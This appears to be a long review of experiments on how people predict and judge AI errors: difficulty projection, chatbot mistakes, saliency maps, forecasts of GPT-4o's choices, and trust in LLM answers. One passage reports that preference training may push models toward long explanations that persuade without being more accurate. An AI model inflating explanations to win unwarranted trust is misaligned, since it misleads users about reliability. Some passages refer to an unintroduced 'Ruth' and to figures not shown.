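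These figures come from a follow-up sample of 117 people. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for about 300 participants, predicting that the neutral presentation would reduce full adoption and lead more people to the best policy. Only the first prediction held in the original sample of 309. Many participants seem to have misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so the follow-up labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". That misjudgement could reasonably explain why the second prediction failed, but the evidence for better decisions still comes from one small sample. Even the gap in full adoption, about 19 points, has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

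It is also unclear whether projection caused the over-adoption. The Morgan group initially expected the AI to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones. By the end of the 60 rounds, these estimates were 71% and 70%, so on average the group had stopped expecting the hard problems to be harder for the AI. They also thought people could solve 72% of the easy problems, about the same as the AI. But on average they had tried the AI on only 14 easy problems. With so few trials, it would match or beat people by luck about a quarter of the time, and even an unbiased learner might then give it every problem.

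Luck doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, though. The neutral presentation also lowered people's initial expectations, to 75% on easy problems and 63% on hard ones, but the difference in full adoption hardly changed when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations. In the original sample, people's final estimates for easy and hard problems were correlated in the Morgan group but not in the black-box group, as we would expect if the human-like presentation encouraged people to think in terms of a single ability.

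### Mistakes no person would make

Besides difficulty, people can project onto machines their sense of which misunderstandings are forgivable. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether they do, using Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey finds the closest match to each question in a stock of prepared questions and gives the prepared answer. Staff have checked all the answers, so when Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

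The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which two users asked the same thing in different words and both got useless answers. For example, when two users asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to install a seat and told the other about brands of baby food. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question that way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other.

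They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three of Dewey's useful answers followed by two useless ones. Unreasonable errors reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, which is only about 6 and 15 people.

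Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stronger reaction was misguided, because Dewey's answers were mostly very useful despite its odd mistakes. The two groups were judging the same chatbot, so their average estimates can't both have been right. To show that odd mistakes are uninformative, however, researchers would still have to compare many chatbots and find that the ones that make stranger mistakes are just as accurate overall.

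Even if the reaction is statistically sound, it is a practical concern because people may lose the most trust over the errors that are least likely to harm them. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food will notice the mistake at once, but a mistake that looks reasonable is more likely to go unnoticed.

### When easy errors made little difference

Earlier research also suggested that errors on easy tasks lower people's opinion of a machine more than errors on difficult ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had people look for targets with an automated aid. People trusted the aid less, and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, when it missed easy targets than when it missed only difficult ones. In a 2022 experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, cited by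 Anthis and colleagues, people judged a model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

Anthis and colleagues therefore expected errors on easy diagrams to make people less willing to use their diagram-drawing tool. In a preregistered experiment, 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

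More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy items and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This result is compatible with that of the mathematics experiment because the two experiments gave people different evidence. Each participant saw one result in the mathematics experiment and ten in the diagram experiment, so people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. According to the model, the easy failures should have lowered their opinion of the tool, but the hard successes should have raised it.

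On the standard item response curve, these effects cancel exactly. If the log-odds of success on task $i$ are $a - d_i$, and the tool gets $r$ of the ten tasks right, the likelihood of an ability $a$ is

$$L(a) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{a r}}{\prod_{i=1}^{10}\left(1+e^{a-d_i}\right)}$$

The denominator depends only on which tasks the tool attempted, and everyone saw the same ten, so only $r$, the number it got right, matters. Someone who fully projects human difficulty and updates perfectly should therefore think equally well of a tool that fails the three simplest diagrams and one that fails the three most complex. Under other curves, the two tools would be judged somewhat differently. With the strong and weak machines from the earlier example, an easy failure plus a hard success gives a 23% chance that the machine is strong, and a hard failure plus an easy success gives 38%. This 15-point gap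 is smaller than the 24-point gap between an easy failure and a hard failure seen alone. The null result in the diagram experiment is therefore weak evidence against projection.

The bids were also an insensitive measure. The tool's observed accuracy was 90% in the one-error group and 50% in the five-error group, which should have lowered bids by 20 cents if people took the record at face value, but bids fell by only 6 cents. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered people's estimates by about 5 points more than a hard one, which is worth less than 3 cents on a 50-cent reward. If bids respond to evidence only three tenths as much as they should, that difference shrinks to less than one cent. Anthis and colleagues recruited enough people to reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in mathematics.

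Two of their other results suggest an effect. Before and after the experiment, participants rated what they expected of AI in general, such as whether it makes them more productive. These ratings changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.036), but would not have been in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This finding came from an exploratory analysis with dozens of comparisons, but it remained significant after a correction for their number. Perhaps people who follow AI had already heard that it can fail at simple things.

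#### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their main result by distinguishing alignment (how well a tool's pattern of errors matches the user's expectations) from clarity (how certain the user is about what the tool can do). A calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can't hold a conversation, and people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, people could notice a pattern of failures on the simplest diagrams about as easily as one on the most complex diagrams. On this account, people didn't mind errors in unexpected places as long as they could tell where the errors would be.

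The distinction is useful, but the experiment varied only alignment, so it can't show that clarity makes up for a lack of alignment. Anthis and colleagues propose making the error pattern harder to notice, for example by scattering errors at random or linking them to unusual characters in the labels. They expect this to reduce reliance more than easy errors did.

Average bids may be the wrong way to test this. Suppose a tool always succeeds on complex diagrams and always fails on simple ones, each success is worth 50 cents, and a user faces equal numbers of each kind of diagram. Someone who has noticed the pattern should bid about 50 cents for complex diagrams and nothing for simple ones. Someone who knows only that the tool works half the time should bid 25 cents for everything. Both bid 25 cents on average, but if every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, the person who has noticed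 the pattern will make an average profit of 12.5 cents per diagram, twice the other's 6.25 cents. It would be better to measure whether people bid different amounts for simple and complex diagrams, and how much they earn.

Comparing the bids in this way would also help detect projection. People who see errors on simple diagrams might learn to bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and an average over all the diagrams would hide both changes.

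Projection doesn't fully explain Madhavan and colleagues' result either. On the standard curve, an aid that misses three easy targets should seem just as able as one that misses three hard ones. But their participants were also looking for the targets, and may have noticed more of the aid's easy misses than its hard ones. If a tool makes five errors on easy tasks and five on hard tasks, a user who can spot all the easy errors but only one of the hard ones will count six errors, five of them easy. In the diagram experiment, participants saw every error, so they couldn't have overlooked more of the hard ones.

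### Whether machine errors follow human difficulty

How much projection misleads people depends on the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux also tried their mathematics problems on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bard's accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, almost exactly the slope people expected of ChatGPT. People who projected this way would have been right about which problems Bard tended to get wrong, though it solved only about 65% of them overall.

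GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 1 point for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. Even this gentle slope matters because GPT-4 made so few errors. On the fitted line, its error rate rises from 2% on the easiest problems to around 10% on the hardest. The slope was only marginally significant, so the estimate is uncertain. But if it is about right, someone with time to check only a few answers would have done better to start with the problems that people find hard.

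*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared the performance of several families of language models with human judgements of difficulty. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too, but even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions on which a user could count on them to make no mistakes. Someone who expected the models to fail where people fail would have been right that harder questions generally produce more errors, but would have trusted the models too much on easy ones.

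"Human difficulty" is an average that may not describe any particular user. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared people's confidence with an image classifier's on ten photographs. The classifier had low confidence on two images about which people were fairly confident, and people also differed widely among themselves. Ten photographs can only illustrate the problem, but it affects every study that measures difficulty by how many people fail. Someone who projects human difficulty onto a machine presumably starts from what they find hard themselves. A mathematician and a poet would then expect a chatbot to fail on different questions, so the average could match the expectations of at most one of them.

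The models in all these studies are now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* tested more recent models on easy questions and reported in November 2026 that the five best answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. A user who expects a leading model to get an easy question right will therefore nearly always be correct. Human difficulty is a poor guide to the remaining errors, since the models tended to do best on the kinds of question that people found hardest. The exam doesn't show whether this pattern extends to truly hard tasks, because all its questions are easy for people.

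The models did worse when the exam measured consistency. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for the five best fell to 86%. Suppose two tools are each right 97% of the time. One always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the rest. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. If we ask both tools every question 24 times, the first will get 97% of the questions right every time, and the second only about 48%.

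People who judge machines by human standards can misjudge a machine's consistency even when they judge its accuracy correctly. A person who can solve an easy puzzle can usually solve it again the next day with the names changed, so a user who sees a chatbot solve it once may expect the same of the chatbot and stop checking its answers.

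## Expectations about a particular answer

Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 97% of the time still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. That decision depends on the question, what the person already thinks the answer is, and the wording of the reply. People also have to guess a machine's answer before seeing it, for instance when they choose which cases to hand over to the machine.

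A person can guess a machine's answer by belief projection, which means assuming that the machine will give the answer they would give themselves. For example, someone who thinks the answer to a sum is 42 expects the machine to give 42. Unlike projecting difficulty, this predicts a particular answer.

### A model of how people read saliency maps

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) builds belief projection into a Bayesian model of how people interpret saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a barn with a weathervane that a classifier labelled "flagpole". Someone who sees only the photograph will probably expect the classifier to label it "barn",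 but may change their mind if the map highlights the weathervane.

Call the photograph $x$, the label $c$ and the saliency map $e$. The model gives the probability that a person who has seen the map will expect the machine to choose label $c$:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The researchers showed a control group the photographs without maps. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the share of that group who thought the machine would choose label $c$.

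For the likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, the model assumes that people compare the machine's map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label. Other participants therefore outlined the parts of each photograph that mattered for a given label, and the researchers averaged their outlines into a map $e^P$. The similarity between the two maps is

$$\text{sim}_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_i)^2}}$$

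where $i$ runs over the pixels. It is 1 if the maps highlight the same areas in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap.

The last step uses a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard put forward in 1987. People who have learned a response to one thing extend it to other things, and Shepard found that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially as the things become less alike. Someone whom a red berry has made ill will avoid a slightly darker berry, but may well eat a yellow one. Applied to saliency maps, the law gives

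$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}_c)\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how fast the likelihood falls, and it is the only quantity that the researchers fitted to people's responses. When there are just two possible labels, dividing one posterior by the other gives a simpler rule:

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid e, x)}{P(c_2 \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\left[\lambda\,(\text{sim}_1 - \text{sim}_2)\right]$$

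Only the difference between the similarities matters, so a map that fits both labels equally well should leave people's expectations where they were.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the barn photograph has two equal parts, the house and the weathervane. The machine's map gives the house a weight of 0.6 and the weathervane 0.8. People would mark only the house to justify "barn" and only the weathervane to justify "flagpole", so the map's similarity is 0.6 for "barn" and 0.8 for "flagpole". If $\lambda$ is 8, the map multiplies the odds of "flagpole" by $\exp(8 \times 0.2)$, or about 5. If a quarter of the control group expected "flagpole", the odds rise from 1:3 to about 5:3, and the model predicts that 62% of people who see the map will expect "flagpole".

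#### The study

The experiment used 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One was the correct label. The other was the classifier's answer if it had made a mistake, or a label it might easily have confused with the correct one if it hadn't. The control group had 41 people, and another 46 also saw saliency maps.

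Without maps, people expected the machine to give the correct label in 73% of trials. The published regression results imply the following rates at which people's predictions matched the machine's actual label:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (30 images) | 86% | 83% |
| Machine wrong (59 images) | 33% | 47% |

The maps helped people predict the machine's mistakes, but even with a map they did slightly worse than a coin toss. The drop from 86% to 83% could easily be due to chance, but the earlier study found a clearer drop, from 85% to 79%, among people who saw both maps and example images. A classifier can reach the right answer by relying on an odd part of the picture, and a map that reveals this makes people doubt the answer.

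Across the 89 images, the model's predictions and people's responses had a rank correlation of 0.86. This is limited evidence for the model, because its prior is the control group's answers, which probably resemble the other group's answers anyway. Adding the maps improved the predictions, reducing the mean squared error by 0.014 compared with the prior alone. A version in which the likelihood did not fall steadily as the maps became less alike did about as badly as the prior alone. This supports a steady decline, but the researchers didn't compare the exponential curve with other declining curves, so the study can't confirm the exact form of Shepard's law.

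### Expecting agreement or expecting accuracy

Yang and colleagues attribute the 73% to belief projection. People find these photographs easy to label, so if they expect the machine to choose the same label they would, they will mostly predict the correct one. But they would make nearly the same predictions if they just thought the machine was accurate.

To separate the two ideas, suppose a person is sure of their own answer with probability $q$ and thinks the machine is right with probability $p$, whatever the photograph. With two labels to choose from, the chance that the machine gives the person's own answer is

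$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

On an easy photograph, where $q$ is close to 1, this is close to $p$. So the 73% could come from people who know nearly every label and expect the machine to be right about three quarters of the time. It could also come from people who fully expect the machine to agree with them but would mislabel a quarter of these photographs themselves. The researchers didn't ask participants for their own labels, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

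In the table, people predicted the correct label for 86% of the images that the machine got right, but only 67% of those it got wrong. These figures should be equal if everyone knew all the labels and expected the same accuracy on every image. Perhaps the images that the machine got wrong were also harder for people to label, or perhaps people could sense which ones it would get wrong.

The earlier study had other evidence for belief projection. When people were familiar with the two categories, they were better at predicting the machine's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. This evidence is also ambiguous, because people who know the right answer should do the same if they expect the machine to be right. Yang and colleagues used the correct label as a proxy for what participants believed, so their analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

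Hard questions would better test whether people project their own answers onto the machine. Suppose someone guesses blindly among four answers and thinks the machine is 90% accurate. They should expect only a 25% chance that the machine will give the answer they picked. If they expect agreement much more often than that, they are projecting. An experiment would need to collect people's own answers, their confidence in them, and their predictions of the machine's answers. Experimenters could also use questions that have no correct answer.

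### Guessing how a classifier mislabels strange images

Researchers can construct images that make a classifier give a confident but bizarre answer, such as calling a pattern of coloured lines a "baseball". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess these answers. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people on five sets of such images, and told most participants that a machine had given "surprising answers", which they should try to guess.

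In the first experiment, people saw 48 abstract patterns and chose between the machine's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a harder version, they chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

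Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the 88% is misleading. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine about once. Anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. On average, participants matched the machine on only about 10% of the images, five times the chance rate of 2%.

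The critics also thought that people were eliminating implausible labels. A glowing orange curve looks more like a volcano than a bagel, so "volcano" is easy to pick when the alternatives are random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives for that image, and similarly plausible labels for nine others. People then chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People also did no better than chance on new images the critics generated, which resembled television static.

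Dujmović and colleagues were mainly arguing about whether these classifiers resemble human vision, but their results also matter for predicting errors. People can often rule out labels that a machine won't give, but they are bad at choosing among the plausible ones. How useful this is depends on how many labels are possible. A driver who suspects that someone has tampered with a speed-limit sign has only a few numbers to consider, whereas a photo-tagging program may have thousands of labels. The participants also knew that the machine's answers were surprising, so the experiments tested whether people can guess which mistake a machine has made, not whether they notice that it has made one.

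One experiment also bears on belief projection. Zhou and Firestone asked a separate group what each pattern looked like, without asking them to think like a machine. This group matched the machine on 9.96% of the images, compared with 10.12% for the group that tried to predict it. People may therefore predict a machine's label by asking themselves what they see. To confirm this, we would need to know whether the two groups also chose the same wrong labels.

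### Predicting an AI's choices

Many decisions depend on taste, such as how much money to give away. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, used such decisions in an experiment with 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants made nine choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, with small sums at stake. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had to choose on a human user's behalf, and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the true figure. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the tasks gave these averages:

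| Task | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens staked, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Guess at two thirds of the group's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\bar X$ is the average human choice, $\bar Y$ the AI's average choice and $\bar P$ the average prediction, the score is

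$$\frac{|\bar P - \bar X|}{|\bar P - \bar X| + |\bar P - \bar Y|}$$

A score of 0 means people expected the AI to choose as people do, and 1 means they predicted its choices perfectly. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the giving task, people expected the AI to be about 4 tokens more generous than they were, but it was about 22 tokens more generous, which gives a score of 0.20. The measure can overstate how well people predicted the AI because it ignores direction. In the staking task, people expected the AI to take more risk than they did, and the score was 0.15 even though the AI took much less.

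The researchers also tested whether people expected the AI to choose as they themselves did, and not only as people do on average, by comparing participants with one another. Everyone was predicting the same GPT-4o figure, but people who gave away more tokens predicted that the AI would give away more. In the 100-token task, every extra 10 tokens a person gave went with a prediction about 3.5 tokens higher. The slopes for the nine tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, where a slope of 1 would mean that people's predictions differed by as much as their choices did.

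He and colleagues put both tendencies into one equation. A person who would choose $a$ predicts that the AI will choose

$$\rho\, a + (1-\rho)\,\bar X + r\,(\bar Y - \bar X)$$

where $\rho$ is how far people project their own choice and $r$ is how far they anticipate the AI's departure from the human average. With the estimates for the giving task ($\rho$ about 0.35 and $r$ about 0.20), someone who would give half of the 100 tokens predicts that the AI will give 39. Someone who would give nothing predicts 22. Both are too low, but the selfish person is further off.

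To check whether participants were just repeating choices they remembered making, the researchers asked them to predict how much of 200 tokens the AI would give away, a choice they hadn't faced themselves. Participants who had been generous in the other giving tasks again expected more generosity from the AI. Their choices about risk were a much weaker predictor of what they expected. People seem to expect the AI to share their traits, such as generosity, as well as their particular answers.

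This is better evidence for belief projection than the photographs provide, because there is no correct amount to give to a stranger. But it doesn't completely rule out the alternative. People who keep all their tokens may think this is sensible. Participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which called it a "powerful decision-making agent", so they may have expected it to do the sensible thing.

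Projection can be reasonable, since a person who knows little about an AI trained on human writing can treat their own choice as one example of what humans do. In a follow-up with 300 new participants, people projected their choices onto the AI about as much as onto other people, with the average slope for the AI at 87% of the slope for people. Their predictions about other people were much more accurate on average, however, because people's choices do resemble other people's.

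The size of the error depends on the model. GPT-4o is no longer a leading system, and the researchers had it answer without first working through the problem. A newer model's choices might be closer to what people expect. The link between people's own choices and their predictions is more likely to last, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI. The AI's role may matter too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports, as its title states, that people expect language models they play against to be rational. But He and colleagues' participants expected the AI to guess 49 in the two-thirds game, which would show little strategic reasoning.

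### Judging an answer that has already arrived

Once the machine has answered, people can use the answer itself to judge whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the probabilities that language models assign to their own answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered short trivia questions. Participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's own probability.

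The researchers measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bins and averaging the gap between belief and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more estimates. If people rate 60 answers at 90% and 40 answers at 50%, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are correct, the calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22 points. For GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 points, mostly because people believed wrong answers. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic had nearly the same error as those who didn't. The models' own probabilities were much better calibrated.

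The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the set and PaLM2 on 50%. A person who knew how well these models did on ordinary exam questions would have overestimated them on this set. The same expectations might be too low for a better model.

A second measure, the AUC, doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. It is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. Participants scored about 59% or 60%, so even after reading the explanations they were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

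#### Wording and length

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and length of the models' answers. Some replies began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Replies came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

People believed confident replies more than hesitant ones, and long replies more than short ones. But long explanations didn't help them tell correct replies from incorrect ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which the researchers interpreted as moderate evidence of no effect.

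Bayes' rule shows when length should matter. A feature of an answer should change the odds that the answer is right by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a long explanation raises someone's belief from 70% to 75%, they are acting as if long explanations were about 1.3 times as common with right answers as with wrong ones. In the experiment, they were about as common with either, because each question appeared about equally often in every style. Participants couldn't have known this, and among people a detailed explanation may well be a sign of knowledge. But a language model can produce a long explanation for any answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on human preferences may make this worse, because people tend to prefer longer explanations.

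The statements of confidence were equally uninformative in the experiment, because the researchers had assigned them regardless of the model's own probability. To estimate the effect of wording that did reflect it, they analysed only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. For these responses, people's beliefs were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, though, and people who used such a system for weeks might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

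A confident tone doesn't always persuade people to change sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI's response to it. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. Sometimes people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Wu and colleagues measured belief in the claim, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured belief in the AI's answer. A person who already held an opinion could therefore find the AI convincing and still not switch.

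#### Comparing the answer with one's own

Most participants in the exam experiments knew little about the subject matter and typically expected to get between 30% and 45% of similar questions right, depending on the topic. People who know more can compare the machine's answer with their own. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers that a language model bases on retrieved documents, found that naming the sources raised trust for factual and technical questions. But some participants ignored the explanations when they felt confident they understood the topic.

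Comparing answers is a sound method if the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose a question has four options, the person has a 60% chance of being right and the machine 80%, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the chance that the machine is right rises to 95%. If they disagree, it falls to 65%, but the machine is still more likely to be right than the person. If they choose the same option whenever both are wrong, as they might with a popular misconception, agreement raises the chance only to 86%.

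Belief projection makes agreement harder to interpret. If someone expects the machine to give their own answer whether or not that answer is right, its agreement gives them no reason to be more confident in the answer.

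## Generalising from one observed answer to another question

Once people know whether a machine got one question right, they can use that to predict how it will do on another. Someone who sees a chatbot fail a chemistry question may start to doubt it on metabolism, but probably not on television sitcoms. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalisation function. If $f$ is the machine, $x'$ the question a person has seen it answer, and $x$ another question, the function gives

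$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

which is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the machine will get $x$ right. Their belief before seeing the answer to $x'$ is $b(x \mid f)$.

The rule can be as irrational as people are. But Vafa and colleagues point out that it could also come from Bayes' rule, if people start with joint beliefs about the two answers. Here is an invented example:

| | Metabolism right | Metabolism wrong | Total |
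|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry right | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Chemistry wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

This person gives the machine a 70% chance of getting the metabolism question right. If it gets the chemistry question right, only the first row is still possible, and the chance rises to 60/70, or 86%. If it gets the chemistry question wrong, the chance falls to 10/30, or 33%. Someone who thought the two questions were unrelated would put 49% in the top left cell, and their estimate would stay at 70% whether or not the machine got the chemistry question right.

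The links that people assume between tasks are therefore part of the prior, and they determine how people generalise. These links may come from a belief that a single ability lies behind both answers, as in the model by Dreyfuss and Raux. Kelly and colleagues found in their trivia experiment that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated. People with this expectation would assign most of their probability to both answers being right or both being wrong.

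This person's estimate moves more after the failure (37 points) than after the success (16 points), as it should for anyone who expected a success.

### A survey of 19,000 inferences

To find out how people generalise in practice, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Respondents read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would get it right. They then saw how a language model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey didn't name any models.

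The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that researchers use to test language models. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning puzzles and other tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them.

For most pairs drawn at random, people's estimates didn't change. People could see links between tasks and still respond this way, because two random questions nearly always come from different tasks, and one answer is weak evidence even about the same task. Ruth, the paralegal whose prior amounts to 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, should raise her estimate by only two points after a success, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider that far. In the trivia experiment, where people did lower their expectations for one subject after disappointing results in another, they had seen scores on whole sets of 12 questions.

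The questions form about 267 million ordered pairs, and most pairs in a random survey would not have changed people's beliefs. The researchers therefore collected the data in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth that BERT rated most likely to do so, and the rest from elsewhere in case BERT had missed some of these pairs. This produced 18,480 judgements. A final test set had 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people, and the majority response counted as the result. The published total of 18,972 examples counts each test pair once.

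Because of this selection, the share of pairs in the dataset that changed beliefs doesn't show how often people generalise. The dataset probably also contains too many links that BERT could detect from the wording of the questions, and too few of any other links people make. The test set is the most selective part, with about two thirds taken from the 1% of pairs that BERT rated most likely to change beliefs and one third from the 1% it rated least likely.

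### Predicting when beliefs will change

The researchers then compared several ways of predicting whether a pair would change people's beliefs. The table gives the AUC of each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | How it used the survey data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | Fitted to all 18,480 judgements | 0.599 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from one task | Fitted to all | 0.688 |
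| BERT | Trained on all | 0.812 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Trained on all | 0.755 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | Trained on all | 0.787 |
| GPT-3.5 | Saw ten examples in its prompt | 0.537 |
| GPT-4 | Saw ten examples in its prompt | 0.640 |

Vafa and colleagues suggest that language models may lose some of the information needed for this task as they get larger, though they allow that better prompts might have helped the newest ones. The scores are poor evidence of this loss. BERT was trained on thousands of judgements, and the researchers averaged five trained copies of it, while GPT-4 was given only ten examples. When the researchers treated two models alike, the more advanced one did better, with the larger Llama beating the smaller and GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5. BERT also had an advantage because it was tested on pairs it had helped to choose. The prompts may also have contained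 a mistake, since the sample prompt in the paper's appendix describes the model's answer to the first question as right and then, a few lines later, as wrong.

BERT's own score shows that it can separate the most obvious links from the most obviously unrelated questions, but shows little about how well it handles the pairs in between. In the test, 43% of pairs changed beliefs. If all of these were among the two thirds that BERT had rated most likely to change beliefs, a predictor that distinguished only between that group and the remaining third would have an AUC of about 0.79. Even on this test, BERT typically gave the actual result a probability of only 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

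BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. On 10,000 random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that a belief would change if the first answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on a sample with a high proportion of changes, but the difference matches the survey data and is what we should expect if people think the machine is usually right.

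Difficulty seems to matter too. A correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's confidence that the LLM would answer a complex chemistry question correctly, but a wrong answer was likely to lower it. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." Another thought of the machine as a computer that should be good at sums, and wrote, "This question is just math, it should know."

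The survey can't show whether people followed Bayes' rule. A two-by-two table has three free numbers, because the four cells must add up to 100%. Each respondent supplied only two numbers per pair, the estimates before and after seeing one result. To recover the whole table, researchers would also have to ask what people expected on the first question. If they then asked what people would have believed after the opposite result, they could check whether the answers were consistent.

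### When people choose the questions

People's generalisations matter because they decide what to use a machine for. A benchmark gives every model the same questions. In use, people choose the questions, and they choose different ones for different models. If $t(x, f)$ is 1 when model $f$ gets question $x$ right and 0 when it doesn't, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the model's work that consists of question $x$, then its performance under human deployment is

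$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f)$$

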